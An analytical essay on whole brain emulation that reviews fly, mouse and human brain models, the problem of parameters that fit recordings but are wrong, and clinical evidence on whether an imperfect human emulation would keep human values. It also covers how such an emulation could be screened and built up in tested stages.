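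Cowley and colleagues started from behaviour instead of wiring. They filmed 459 pairs of courting flies, silencing one of 23 types of visual neuron in the male in each experiment. They then trained an artificial network that passed all its visual input through 23 units, one for each type. When they trained it on males with a silenced type, they switched off the matching unit. The network learned to predict the males' movements and songs, but its units showed only a 35 percent correlation with the responses of real neurons. The silencing experiments evidently made the units somewhat similar to the neurons they represent, but not enough to make the network an emulation.

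In September 2026 a larger map appeared in the journal *Cell*. It covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, with the connection through the neck intact. The map contains 166,700 neurons and took 44 person-years of human checking, according to *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Modellers can now follow a signal from the eyes to the neurons that move the legs in a single male fly, but they still have to work out how strong the signal is at each step.

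### Flies in simulated bodies

Earlier in 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video of the brain controlling a simulated body. In the announcement, which appears in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, the company attributes several behaviours to the emulated brain's own circuits. It also gives the earlier brain model's accuracy as 95 percent, while Zanichelli and colleagues give 91 percent.

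According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon combined a published body model, a fly connectome and part of the fly's visual system. It joined them using deep reinforcement learning, in which an artificial neural network learns by trial and error which outputs earn a reward. Srinivas Turaga, whose laboratory helped build the fly-vision model, said that any random network joined to the body in this way might make it walk. Eon hadn't published the details of its method, so he couldn't tell whether its fly was any more accurate than one driven by a random network. Shiu largely conceded the point, saying that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

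In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed how serious this problem is by giving a fly's body a worm's brain. The body had 148 sensors that reported the angles of its legs and body and how fast those angles were changing. The researchers fed these signals at random into the 82 sensory neurons of a worm connectome, ignoring whether each neuron normally detects touch or smell. The signals spread through a model of all 302 of the worm's neurons, with connection strengths taken from synapse counts. A separate artificial network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs.

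Only this last network learned anything. Training rewarded it for copying the joint movements of real walking flies, and it learned to walk very realistically, with natural joint angles and leg coordination. Yet worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has in its whole nervous system. Brunton and colleagues call the model "scientifically meaningless", and they intended it to be.

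They argue that the worm's connectome merely supplied signals varied enough for the trained network to use, and that a randomly connected network would have done just as well. They give no results for a random network, and the journal's reviewers asked for more extensive analyses. But the main demonstration doesn't depend on that comparison. If a model with the wrong brain can walk, walking is almost no evidence that a model has the right one. Anyone who claims that a connectome produces a behaviour should therefore show that the connectome does better than a scrambled version with the same training.

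Few of the demonstrations that followed the male connectome's release come close to that standard. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* covered flies that ran the video games *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. 新智元 described one in *Minecraft*, which a Georgia Tech graduate student built in two days with the AI model GPT-6 Astra, and concluded that whole-brain simulation was coming within reach of individuals. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) examined the demonstrations with available source code and found that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the fly that plays *Beat Saber*, a rhythm game, said it had overtrained on one track and couldn't play others. AI has made it much quicker to connect a brain model to a body or a game, but that doesn't make the brain model more accurate.

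### Mice and humans

The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex from the MICrONS project. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before mapping the tissue, researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons over 14 sessions while the mouse was alive, so they have both structure and activity for many of the same cells. Much of the map still comes from automatic tracing, and by January 2025 people had checked and cleaned just over 1,700 axons.

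Some of the most accurate predictions of mouse brain activity come from a deep neural network that Wang and colleagues (2025) trained on 900 minutes of recordings from visual cortex. It predicted how neurons would respond to films that weren't in its training data, and its simulated cells had realistic preferences for orientation and position. Its central part, trained on eight mice, also worked for new mice after the researchers retrained the parts around it. But the network's internal connections don't correspond to those of a mouse brain, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation.

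Researchers have often had to test models with more biological detail against data from other brain areas. The Blue Brain Project's rat model represents a part of the cortex that doesn't mainly process whisker signals, but its builders tested it partly with simulated whisker movements and visual-like stimuli. The model's responses resembled recordings from living animals on a timescale of milliseconds, but some of those recordings came from other areas of cortex.

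The Fudan model of a whole human brain has 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. That is roughly 600 synapses per neuron, which Asimov Press estimates is five to ten times too few. The run used about 14,000 graphics processors and covered about five minutes of biological time. At its slowest, it ran at about 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes would take ten hours to simulate at that rate.

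The group first tuned a smaller network of 200 million neurons, then adjusted the full model until its activity resembled functional MRI scans of people evaluating images. Functional MRI measures slow changes in blood flow that reflect the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time. The correlation between the model and the scans was above 0.98 in the regions that received input and 0.75 across the cortex. After further training, the model's predictions of people's emotional ratings of the images had a correlation of 0.655 with the real ratings.

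The human model's numbers look better than the fly model's, but they are much weaker evidence that it matches a real brain, because it had to reproduce averages that its builders had used to tune it, while the fly model had to predict the effects of individual types of neuron. Someone could swap the roles of thousands of neurons within a region of the human model and hardly change the scan. The run does show that a computer can handle a network of this size.

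An earlier Japanese model of the human cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, has a similar weakness. During a simulated reflexive eye movement, certain cells in the model fired 50 to 80 times a second. This counted as a match because measurements from various animals range from 20 to 100.

### Different parameters, same activity

A model like BAAIWorm can match recordings with the wrong parameter values, and a small circuit shows how. Suppose that neuron D receives excitation from neuron A and inhibition from neuron B. Its firing rate is *aA* − *bB*, where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two connections. A and B respond to the same stimulus and always fire at the same rate. Here are two possible models of this little circuit, with firing rates in pulses per second:

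| | *a* | *b* | D's rate when A and B both fire at 20 | D's rate when B is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| Model 2 | 10 | 8 | 40 | 200 |

The two models make identical predictions for every recording of the intact circuit, however long it lasts. The recordings establish only that *a* − *b* = 2, and infinitely many pairs of numbers satisfy that. The models' predictions differ as soon as something affects B alone, such as an injury, a drug or a new experience. A connectome can't be used to tell the models apart either, because both have the same wiring.

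Zanichelli and colleagues, citing the neuroscientist Eve Marder, call this problem parameter degeneracy. It gets worse as models get larger. Even one simulated neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters, according to Asimov Press, and detailed versions often have millions.

The builders of the Allen Institute's model of mouse visual cortex adjusted its connections until the firing rates matched recordings, and the neurons' preferences for particular directions of movement came out realistic too. Rimehaug and colleagues (2023) then checked something the builders hadn't fitted, the pattern of electric current flowing into and out of cells at different depths of the cortex, and found that the model got it wrong. They improved the match by changing the connection strengths and adding feedback connections that the original lacked. The original model had produced the right firing rates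 partly for the wrong reasons, which couldn't have been discovered from the firing rates alone.

Modellers can reduce the problem by using fewer free parameters. Shiu's team assumed that connection strength depends only on synapse count, which left one number to fit. Lappalainen's team made neurons of the same type share their settings. These assumptions are surely wrong in detail, but the tests suggest they are good enough for some fly circuits.

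The more direct remedy is to disturb neurons one at a time and watch how the others respond, which would distinguish the two models in the table. A fly brain has nearly 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, too many to test. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) point out that only about 0.01 percent of pairs share a synapse, and suggest testing just those, which number around two million. This would miss any influence that spreads chemically between neurons with no synapse in common, which is known to matter in worms.

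### What nobody can measure in a human

These remedies mostly depend on experiments that nobody can do on people. The optical methods that record thousands of animal neurons at once require genetic engineering and direct access to the brain, so Zanichelli and colleagues consider them not viable in humans. That leaves researchers with electrodes. One study recorded 596 neurons in total from eight people undergoing brain surgery, at most about 100 at a time, in sessions of 10 to 20 minutes. Implants can record for years, but a standard type often picks out fewer than 150 separate neurons.

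Researchers also can't switch a chosen neuron on or off in a living human brain. They can measure the properties of single neurons in slices of tissue that surgeons have removed, but this doesn't show what those neurons do in a thinking person. Magnetic stimulation and deep brain stimulation work in living people but affect large numbers of neurons at once.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recording every neuron in a human brain is permanently out of reach, because the trade-off between detail and coverage appears to be fundamental. That is a strong claim, but they also doubt that anyone will record a whole mouse brain in the foreseeable future, and a human brain is about a thousand times larger. The wiring, by contrast, can be mapped from a dead brain, so a project could spend years scanning it. The largest human sample mapped so far is about one cubic millimetre. When researchers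 released the map, they had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

Anyone building a human emulation would therefore have to infer most of what its neurons do from how they look and what molecules they contain, using rules learned from animals. Nobody can yet do this reliably. Machine learning may find good rules, but they would be hard to check because there would be so little recorded human neural activity to compare them with. A human emulation would then rely on gap-filling more than any animal model does, including in the regions that matter most for values.

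### Mandelbaum's doubts

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* (2022) that even a complete connectome may not be enough to copy a mind, though people who hope to copy minds often assume it would be. Drugs can bring on sleep, excitement or hallucinations within minutes, probably without changing the connectome at all, and hormones such as testosterone affect aggression. So some differences below the level of wiring must affect the mind.

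Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two possibilities. One is that the mind still depends only on what its parts do, but the relevant parts are smaller than neurons. Emulation would then remain possible in principle, but it would need far more data and would no longer be a shortcut, which was its main attraction. The other is that consciousness depends on the biological material itself, so software couldn't have it.

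The philosopher Ned Block defends the second view partly with a classic experiment. People glimpse twelve letters in three rows and can then name three or four in any row that the experimenter points to. If the experimenter doesn't point to a row, they can name only three or four letters in total. Block takes this to mean that they consciously see more than they can report, so being conscious can't just mean being available for report. Others dispute that reading. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological view is still a serious contender, not that it is true.

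He then argues that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. If uploads felt nothing, they might want nothing, and on many theories a system with no desires has no beliefs either. Such uploads would be "giant calculators" that people didn't understand or know how to control.

The first part of this argument is a good criticism of existing models, which simplify or omit most of this chemistry. It is a weaker objection to emulation as a goal, because the 2008 roadmap and Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum both allow for neuromodulators. How much harder neuromodulators make the task depends on whether modellers can summarise their effects or have to track each molecule.

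The argument that an emulation would do nothing because it felt nothing is weaker. If an emulation reproduced the brain's causes and effects, it would send the same signals to its muscles as the original, whether or not it felt anything. It would look for food and argue with its builders. Philosophers could still deny that it had real desires, but people dealing with it would have to predict its behaviour as if it did. Mandelbaum's worry about motivation applies better to a partial emulation that has a person's wiring but not the chemistry behind that person's drives. Such a system might well do nothing useful until its developers trained it to pursue a goal they chose.

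## Would a nearly complete human emulation keep human values?

Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) presents emulation as a way to make software that shares human values simply because it is based on a human brain. That is reasonable to expect of a perfect copy, but whether an imperfect copy would share those values depends on its gaps and errors. It might lack the parts of the brain that make people care about one another, or it might have them and then learn the wrong things. It might also contain parts that engineers had to invent because they couldn't measure the real ones.

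### Where drives come from

Byrnes's division of the brain explains how a mind could lose its values but keep its abilities. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of human brain volume and includes the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus and amygdala. Byrnes thinks it starts life producing more or less random signals and becomes useful as experience adjusts its billions or trillions of connections. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares the young cortex to an untrained neural network that could learn to drive a car or produce language.

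The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is more like ordinary software. It has specific, evolved rules encoded in the genome, and many of them work without learning. One makes a mouse run from a dark shape expanding overhead, because the shape is often a bird. This reflex can't rely on the visual cortex, because the cortex organises itself through experience and no gene can specify in advance which of its neurons will come to detect birds. The steering subsystem therefore does its own visual processing in a separate structure, the superior colliculus.

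The steering subsystem also trains the learning subsystem with reward signals. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while a human's might reward gaining social status, so animals with similar learning algorithms can turn out very different. In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, Byrnes traces all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, directly or indirectly to these innate drives. In his account, the cortex rather than the hypothalamus learns the concept of justice, and signals from the steering subsystem make acting on it feel worthwhile.

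Byrnes expects that a human-like AI would need an innate drive like curiosity early in training, since otherwise it might never learn much about the world. But he thinks intelligence doesn't require sympathy, guilt or a sense of fairness, because people are generally intelligent despite enormous variation in their social instincts. He has known high-functioning sociopaths who could make elaborate plans and could have answered quiz questions about ethics correctly, but weren't motivated to behave ethically.

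An emulation with an accurate cortex and badly copied drives might be as clever as the person scanned but lack whatever made that person safe. This combination is fairly likely, because the cortex is repetitive and should be easier to model than the steering subsystem, which produces the drives and has many specialised cell types.

Byrnes's acquaintances are weak evidence, though, and sociopaths aren't missing a hypothalamus. The boundary between the subsystems is also not entirely clear. When a reader asked whether curiosity might come from the way the cortex and neighbouring regions are organised, Byrnes replied that if a connection between the two subsystems does something important, the choice of which one to credit is somewhat arbitrary. If social drives depend partly on the cortex, a good copy of the cortex would preserve more of a person's values than his theory suggests.

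A scanned adult has also spent decades learning from these drives. Her cortex stores much of what she learned, including her love for her friends and her habits of honesty. Without the drives, she might keep her values for a while but slowly lose them as she learned new things. A generic human brain that grew up in software without the drives might never acquire those values.

### Evidence from brain damage

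Neurologists have seen a similar contrast in people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region on the lower and inner surfaces of the frontal lobes. Byrnes would count this region as part of the learning subsystem, so these cases don't directly test his claims about the hypothalamus, but they show whether people can lose much of their concern for others while keeping most other abilities.

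In 1999 neurologists at the University of Iowa described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage as babies. A vehicle had run over one at 15 months, and she had seemed to recover within days. Surgeons had removed a tumour from the other's right frontal lobe when he was three months old. Both grew up in stable middle-class homes, with siblings who behaved normally, and scored normally on tests of intelligence, memory and language. Yet they stole, lied frequently, attacked people and neglected their own children, and neither showed any guilt. They approached moral dilemmas mainly by asking how to avoid punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds.

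People who suffer this damage as adults tend to do better. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* describes them as typically normal in language, memory and general intelligence, but egocentric, lacking in empathy and bad at making decisions. The Iowa team, which had studied more than 25 such patients, reported that they generally don't steal or attack people. They still know the social rules they learned before the injury, and any harm they do is usually to themselves.

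A later study from the same university, described in *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (University of Iowa, 2014), compared patients by their age at injury. The patients judged 50 imaginary situations, some of which set their own interests against a moral rule. One patient injured in early childhood thought it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss. Patients injured before age five approved of selfish actions most often, followed by those injured between 8 and 17. Those injured as adults answered much like healthy people. Even the patients with early injuries usually approved of actions like lying to protect others from physical harm, so they seem to have valued other people's welfare but given it too little weight against their own.

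This suggests that people need the region more to acquire basic moral judgement than to keep it. An emulation of a particular adult might therefore keep that judgement even if the region were copied imperfectly, because it would start with the judgement already learned. The risk is greater for a generic emulation that has to learn its values from scratch, since a small gap in the emulation might prevent it from ever learning them.

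But people can judge well and still behave badly. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) measured how hard people would work for somebody else. They tested 25 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, 15 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 healthy people. On each trial, participants could rest and receive one credit, or squeeze a handle at 30 to 70 percent of their maximum strength for two to ten credits. The credits turned into money, which went to an anonymous stranger on half the trials. Patients with ventromedial damage worked about as willingly for themselves as the others did, but they earned roughly a quarter less for the stranger than either comparison group. They also squeezed less hard for the stranger.

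The three groups had similar cognitive ability, so this is good evidence that motivation to help others can decline while general ability survives. The effect was modest, and the patients were far from malicious, still earning the stranger about three quarters as much as the others did. Damage near the midline was associated with less helping, while damage a little further to the side was associated with more. An emulation with a fault in this region could therefore be kinder or less kind than the original, and might seem healthy either way.

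Beadle, Paradiso and Tranel (2018), in *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering*, tested how patients behaved after an event designed to evoke empathy and reached a similar conclusion about the region. Frontotemporal dementia can cause a comparable loss more gradually. People with its behavioural form often become indifferent to their families and careless about social rules while their memory is still fairly good. But the disease spreads through the brain, so it is hard to tell which missing tissue caused which change.

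### Callous, but rarely capable

The clinical evidence supports the claim that people can lose concern for others without losing their general intelligence, but it gives much less support to the idea of a *capable* mind without human values. Neither of the two Iowa patients whose brains were damaged in infancy could hold a job or make realistic plans, and both did badly on a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead. Their aggression was impulsive, and their attempts to cover up what they had done were childlike. This kind of damage seems to impair long-term planning along with concern for others, and most people with brain damage don't become dangerous.

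Psychopathy is probably a closer match for the feared emulation, because some psychopaths plan well. Daniel Tranel, whose study compared ages at injury, told the University of Iowa that a typical psychopath's brain looks entirely normal in a CT or MRI scan. The difference must be something those scans don't show. The builders of an emulation might likewise miss the fault that removed its concern for others, because it could be too subtle to stand out in a comparison of anatomy.

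Brains tolerate some large disturbances as well as the small ones Eth describes. People who have lost a lot of tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. But the brain tolerates some losses better than others. The Iowa team noted that some children lose the entire left cerebral cortex at about the age when the team's two patients were injured. These children grow up with language problems that seem milder than the patients' social and moral ones. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes the same pattern in other research, where earlier damage causes milder cognitive problems but worse problems in social and moral reasoning.

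Recovery also depends on the brain's ability to reorganise itself, which requires working update rules, so a frozen emulation would keep its gaps. Even if the emulation could learn, its builders could not rely on teaching it better behaviour. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, attempts to correct the behaviour of people with early damage to this region can fail repeatedly. One of the Iowa patients had gone through several treatment facilities, and neither rewards nor drugs had helped.

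### Slightly wrong learning

An emulation could include every region and still come to differ from the original if its update rules were slightly wrong. Drugs, genes and sleep loss give some idea of how sensitive these rules are. SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, alter how people process emotions. Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, impair memory formation. The COMT gene encodes an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, and a change to a single amino acid in the enzyme measurably affects how people think. Lack of sleep disrupts the process that turns recent experiences into lasting memories, partly by affecting protein synthesis.

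The mind still functions after each of these changes. People on benzodiazepines, for example, can hold a conversation but may remember little of it later. Existing models of plasticity mostly reproduce what synapses do when experimenters stimulate them in a particular way, and they have no inputs for hormones, sleep or gene expression. An emulation that used these models might therefore resemble someone who has taken an unfamiliar drug for months. Friends would recognise the person but might notice that they handled emotions differently or no longer learned from their mistakes.

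The comparison with drugs is also partly reassuring. Many people take antidepressants for years and go on loving their children, and people with either common version of the COMT gene can be decent. These examples show that mood, memory and thinking are sensitive to small molecular changes, but they don't show that moral values are. An emulation could go wrong in more ways, though, because its update rules could have many errors at once and could push it into states that no living brain can reach.

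The effect of small errors over time depends on whether they cancel out. Imagine, unrealistically, that a single number measures how much a person cares about strangers, and that faulty learning changes it by 0.1 percent of its original value each day. If each change is equally likely to be up or down, the typical net change after *n* days is 0.1 × √*n* percent, or 2 percent after 400 days. If every change is downward, the number falls by 0.1 × *n* percent, or 40 percent after 400 days.

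A reader of the 2026 essay drew a similar distinction, suggesting that random noise in the firing of every neuron might average out, while subtly wrong memories could do much more damage. The author replied that real errors wouldn't be much like random noise, because whole areas of neural dynamics would be absent or distorted. The emulation might fail to form certain concepts, for example, or to dread things it ought to dread, and these failures would compound. This seems right, because a mechanism that modellers leave out is missing every time it should act.

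Even systematic errors might stop accumulating if something counteracts them. Suppose that each day, faulty learning lowers the emulation's concern for strangers by a fixed amount *b*, while its innate drives close a fraction *r* of the gap between its present concern and the original level. The two effects balance when the gap reaches *b*/*r*. If *b* is 0.1 percent of the original level and *r* is 1 percent, the emulation never loses more than a tenth of its concern for strangers. But if badly copied drives reduce *r* to 0.1 percent, it eventually loses all of it. Missing drives and wrong update rules could therefore do much more harm together than either would alone.

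### What training rewards

The builders of a human emulation would probably have to rely heavily on gap-filling. The 2026 essay argues that this gradually removes the reason for trusting an emulation, because training is much more likely to find some other mechanism that works than the one the human brain uses.

The essay imagines an emulation that is just like a human for 30 seconds, then slowly becomes more alien as artificial learning rules take over. For example, a project might copy a woman's wiring and forward dynamics accurately but be unable to measure her learning rules. The engineers might then write substitutes and adjust them until the emulation learns new tasks as quickly as she did.

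For the first 30 seconds, nearly everything the emulation does depends on connections copied from her brain. A colleague asks for help, and the emulation says it is too busy, as she might have done. The colleague is upset. In her brain, guilt would have changed some synapses and made her a little more likely to help next time. The engineers tuned the emulation's learning rules only for learning tasks quickly, so the rules may not respond to the colleague's reaction, or may strengthen the habit of refusing because it left more time for work. After thousands of such moments, the emulation still has her memories and her way of talking, but it has learned different lessons than she would have.

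The essay doesn't present 30 seconds as a measurement, and nobody has built anything that could test it. But the example shows why a test of learning ability could miss the problem. The emulation would pass because it learns as fast as the engineers intended.

Its builders could choose a better target by training it to imitate the woman's behaviour over many months, which would penalise it for refusing to help where she would have agreed. But we know from language models that imitating people fairly accurately is easier than working the way they do inside, and a good imitator may behave very differently from her in unfamiliar situations. The builders could also train it to match recordings of her neurons, which would be a stricter test, but human recordings are too sparse to rule out models that match them with the wrong parameters.

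The fly-vision model is the best evidence that training on a task can fill the gaps in a brain model. Its builders knew which task to use, but nobody knows which task would make a simulated hypothalamus produce compassion.

Using training to fill gaps in an emulation may produce one that is competent but quite unlike the original, because training discards the versions that break and keeps the ones that perform well. Byrnes expects most random changes to break an emulation, though a commenter in the discussion of *Examples informing my pessimism on uploading* suspected they would do less damage. If most changes did break it, bad gap-filling would be fairly harmless, but training doesn't make changes at random.

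### Could short-lived copies avoid the problem?

If an emulation takes time to drift, its operators could restart it before it drifts far. One reader of the 2026 essay proposed doing this with large groups of emulations, each accurate for a limited time. For example, an emulation of Alice would give parts of a problem to emulations of Bob and Claire and judge their answers. New copies from the same scans would then replace them. The reader thought people could trust Alice's judgement much more than an arbitrary AI's.

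Restarting would limit drift within each copy. In the earlier example, a copy that ran for a day would lose only 0.1 percent of its concern for strangers. But a copy also has to run long enough to be useful. According to the essay, copies that ran for 30 seconds would be unable to tell good work from bad, so they would have to accept some terrible work or reject almost everything. Copies that ran for two minutes, or even 30, probably couldn't "save the world" within five years, according to the essay, but it was somewhat plausible that copies lasting five to ten hours could, and a month would probably be enough. Groups of copies lasting only a few hours might still need 100 or even 10,000 times as much computing power as having people do the work in the ordinary way.

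These are guesses, as the author says, but they point to a difficulty with the proposal. A frozen emulation might be enough for a few seconds' work, but one working on a hard problem for a month needs accurate update rules. The author suspects that making an emulation accurate for six months would be about as hard as making one that stays human almost indefinitely. The copies may therefore become useful only when they last long enough to need the mechanisms that restarting was supposed to make unnecessary.

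### Would psychiatrists notice?

Byrnes has suggested that even if the builders have got the innate drives wrong, they might run the emulation for about a minute, before it becomes completely deranged, and ask what feels different. Its answers could help them correct the drives and try again. This might work for an emulated adult who remembers feeling sympathy and notices its absence. But people don't always know what is wrong with them. The Iowa patient who had been injured at 15 months blamed other people for her misdeeds and denied having any difficulty with her behaviour.

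Eth expects an emulation to be much easier to screen than de novo AI, because psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about diagnosing antisocial tendencies in human minds. Unlike an ordinary clinic, the emulation's builders could also repeat a test from exactly the same starting state, or test the person before the scan and compare the results with the emulation's.

They would need to choose the tests carefully, though. People who suffer ventromedial damage as adults often pass standard neurological exams, and they can solve social problems described to them in a laboratory. Their difficulties are more obvious when they have to make choices and live with the consequences. In one gambling game, players choose cards from several decks, some of which offer large immediate rewards but greater losses later. Healthy players learn to avoid these bad decks and begin to sweat slightly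 before choosing a risky card. Patients with this damage keep choosing the bad decks and don't sweat beforehand.

An interview would therefore be a weak way to screen an emulation. A game like this, or the grip-strength task that Lockwood and colleagues used, would probably reveal more, because the emulation would have to act on its preferences. Instead of measuring sweat, the builders could look at the simulated signals that would have caused it. But psychiatrists developed their tests for human disorders, and they may have no test for the effects of synapses that follow rules an engineer invented.

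A researcher named Brown told the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, that scientists have no consensus on what "good enough" means for an emulation. Brown also warned that people could harm themselves by giving up their agency to build a digital model that isn't really "them". The person scanned would suffer that loss even if the model harmed no one else.

### A faithful copy in a strange situation

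An emulation that passed every test could still be untrustworthy, because its situation would be unlike any that the person it copies has faced. The 2026 essay concedes that even a complete human emulation might be both very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. It would be under immense pressure, and power might corrupt it. If it also altered its own mind, it could accidentally damage its values.

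Byrnes also points out that an adult brain has learned to control one particular body in the real world, and may be badly adapted to a virtual one. He doesn't think this is necessarily a serious problem, since people adapt to paralysis and to the removal of glands. But a test in a comfortable simulated room might be a poor guide to how an emulation would behave after months of working at high speed with only its own copies to talk to.

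Choosing carefully whom to emulate could help. Eth expects that more people would want to upload someone significantly more ethical than themselves than someone significantly less ethical, especially while the technology is new and the public is arguing about who should go first, but he thinks this might not last. If companies could copy emulated workers cheaply, they would presumably choose the most profitable ones, which would probably outweigh any preference for ethical people.

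The danger from a dishonest or unstable emulation depends on what it can do. Eth notes that seven billion beings with human-level intelligence already existed when he was writing, and none had taken over the world. A single emulation that thinks at roughly human speed would probably be no more dangerous than a clever person with a computer, and people could switch it off.

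## Does testing brain regions separately show that the whole is safe?

Testing each brain region separately would find many faults, but it couldn't show that a whole emulation was safe. Regions that pass their own tests can still behave badly together, and a person's values probably don't lie in any one of them. A careful project would also test the regions as it joined them, and practise on animals before trying a human. These steps would reveal much more, but they can't settle whether an emulation has kept a person's morality.

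### The case for building in steps

Adding one tested region at a time makes faults easier to find, because a new problem probably comes from the latest region or its connections. If a project instead assembles a whole human brain at once and it behaves strangely, the cause could be anywhere among 86 billion neurons. Testing small regions also suits the available data, because in mammals researchers can map both the wiring and the activity of every neuron only in small volumes, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

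At two workshops run by Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports early-stage technology, Randal Koene argued for working in steps. In 2023 he recommended starting with simulations instead of living tissue, and finding ways to measure success and stop errors from accumulating. In a simulation, researchers can build an artificial network, hide its settings, try to reconstruct it from the sort of data a brain scan would provide, and compare the result with the original. They can't make this comparison with a real brain because they don't know its true settings.

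By the next workshop, Koene had condensed the many possible criteria for success to eight (Rao, 2024, *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*). He also presented a platform on which researchers could start with simple reconstruction problems and move on to harder ones. His ultimate goal was a model of a particular animal that could reproduce one of that animal's memories.

A group at the 2023 workshop proposed a similar project called "Simple Set of Neurons". They would find the simplest thing worth uploading, perhaps a slice of brain or a very small animal, then emulate it and check whether a memory had survived. They would learn from any failures and improve the method before trying something more complex. The proposal won a $2,000 grant, enough to pay someone to write a full specification.

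The Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads project would test a whole animal instead of its parts. Researchers would film and record a mouse throughout its life and train an artificial network to behave like it. When the mouse was two years old, they would give it and the model new tasks and compare their reactions. A scan of the mouse's connectome would then help show whether the model worked in an equivalent way. The group estimated the cost at about $10 million, while the estimate for a low-fidelity mouse at the 2024 workshop was at least $20 million. Rao reports that the institute planned to offer a $1 million prize for a low-fidelity mouse.

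The strongest version of the staged proposal combines these ideas. The project would first test its reconstruction methods on artificial networks. It would then emulate each region of an animal's brain separately, checking it against recordings and against what happens when experimenters silence or stimulate some of its neurons. Next, it would join the regions one by one, testing the result each time. It would do this for a worm, a fly, a mouse and a monkey, and attempt a human only if the monkey emulation had no unexplained faults. This is much safer than building a human brain all at once.

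### Replacing part of a living brain

A region tested in isolation has no real brain to respond to it. Replacing one region of a living brain with an emulation would solve this problem. The philosopher David Chalmers described an extreme version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Each month for 100 months, surgeons replace another one percent of a person's brain with circuits that do the same job.

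Chalmers wanted to know whether the person would survive and remain conscious, but the procedure would also be a demanding test of each part. The new part would exchange live signals with the rest of the brain while the person worked, slept and argued with their family. If the person became cruel soon after an operation, the doctors would suspect the part they had just installed.

The closest thing anyone has tried is a memory prosthesis for the hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues tested one in eight people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in that region for medical reasons. For each patient, the team fitted a mathematical model that used the firing of cells in one part of the hippocampus to predict the firing of cells in the next part. While the patient looked at a picture, the device stimulated the second group of cells in the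 pattern the model predicted. The patients' memory for pictures improved by about 35 percent.

A later trial by the same group, published in 2024, had more mixed results. It tested 14 patients' memory for several categories of picture. Stimulation made a marked difference in about 22 percent of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one.

These trials show that a model of one region can exchange useful signals with a living brain. But the device helped an existing hippocampus rather than replacing it. It also modelled the statistics of a small number of neurons instead of copying the circuit, so it was not an emulation. A better score on a memory test is therefore weak evidence that an artificial part works like the real one.

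Even if surgeons could carry out Chalmers's procedure, living tissue might hide faults in the artificial parts. Brains adapt to such parts, which is how people learn to understand speech through a cochlear implant. In the second year of the procedure, most of the person's brain would still be alive and could compensate for small errors. By the eighth year, little living tissue would be left to compensate, and errors that had been harmless might start to matter. The person might not notice the change, since people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex often don't see that their behaviour has changed.

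### Two hundred good regions

A simple illustration shows how small doubts about each region add up. Suppose a brain has 200 regions, and an emulated region that passes its tests has a 0.99 probability of really being right. These numbers are invented. If the regions are right or wrong independently of one another, the probability that all of them are right is

0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.13.

If each of the 200 regions independently had a 99 percent chance of being right, two would be wrong on average. To have a 95 percent chance that every region was right, the project would need a probability of about 0.9997 for each one. Proving that a region met that standard would be very hard, especially because a model can match the recordings it is tested against even when its parameters are wrong.

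The calculation assumes that regions fail for unrelated reasons. In practice they would use the same neuron models and software, and lack the same chemistry. In the extreme case, one shared flaw would cause every failure, so either all 200 regions would be right or none would. The probability that all were right would then be 0.99 instead of 0.13, but in the remaining one percent of cases every region would be wrong, and none would stand out from the rest.

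The calculation also assumes that every region has to be emulated correctly. Many errors would be harmless, and if only 20 regions mattered for safety, the probability that all of them were correct would be about 0.82. But nobody knows which 20 they would be. The calculation is too optimistic in one way, because it leaves out faults that appear only when regions that work well separately start to interact.

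### What changes when regions are joined

To test an emulated region separately, researchers would probably play it recordings of the signals the real region received, then compare its output with the real region's. Without suitable recordings, they have to invent the input. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how the Blue Brain Project's modellers injected random electrical noise into their simulated rat neurons to stand in for missing connections from elsewhere in the brain. This is a sensible way to study one patch of cortex, but neither noise nor a recording responds to what the patch does.

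In a real brain, many regions send signals back to the regions that drive them, so an error can return to where it started. Suppose a signal going round such a loop is wrong by one percent, and each trip multiplies the error by 1.05. After 100 trips, the error is about 131 percent of the signal. If each trip multiplies it by 0.95 instead, the error falls to about 0.006 percent.

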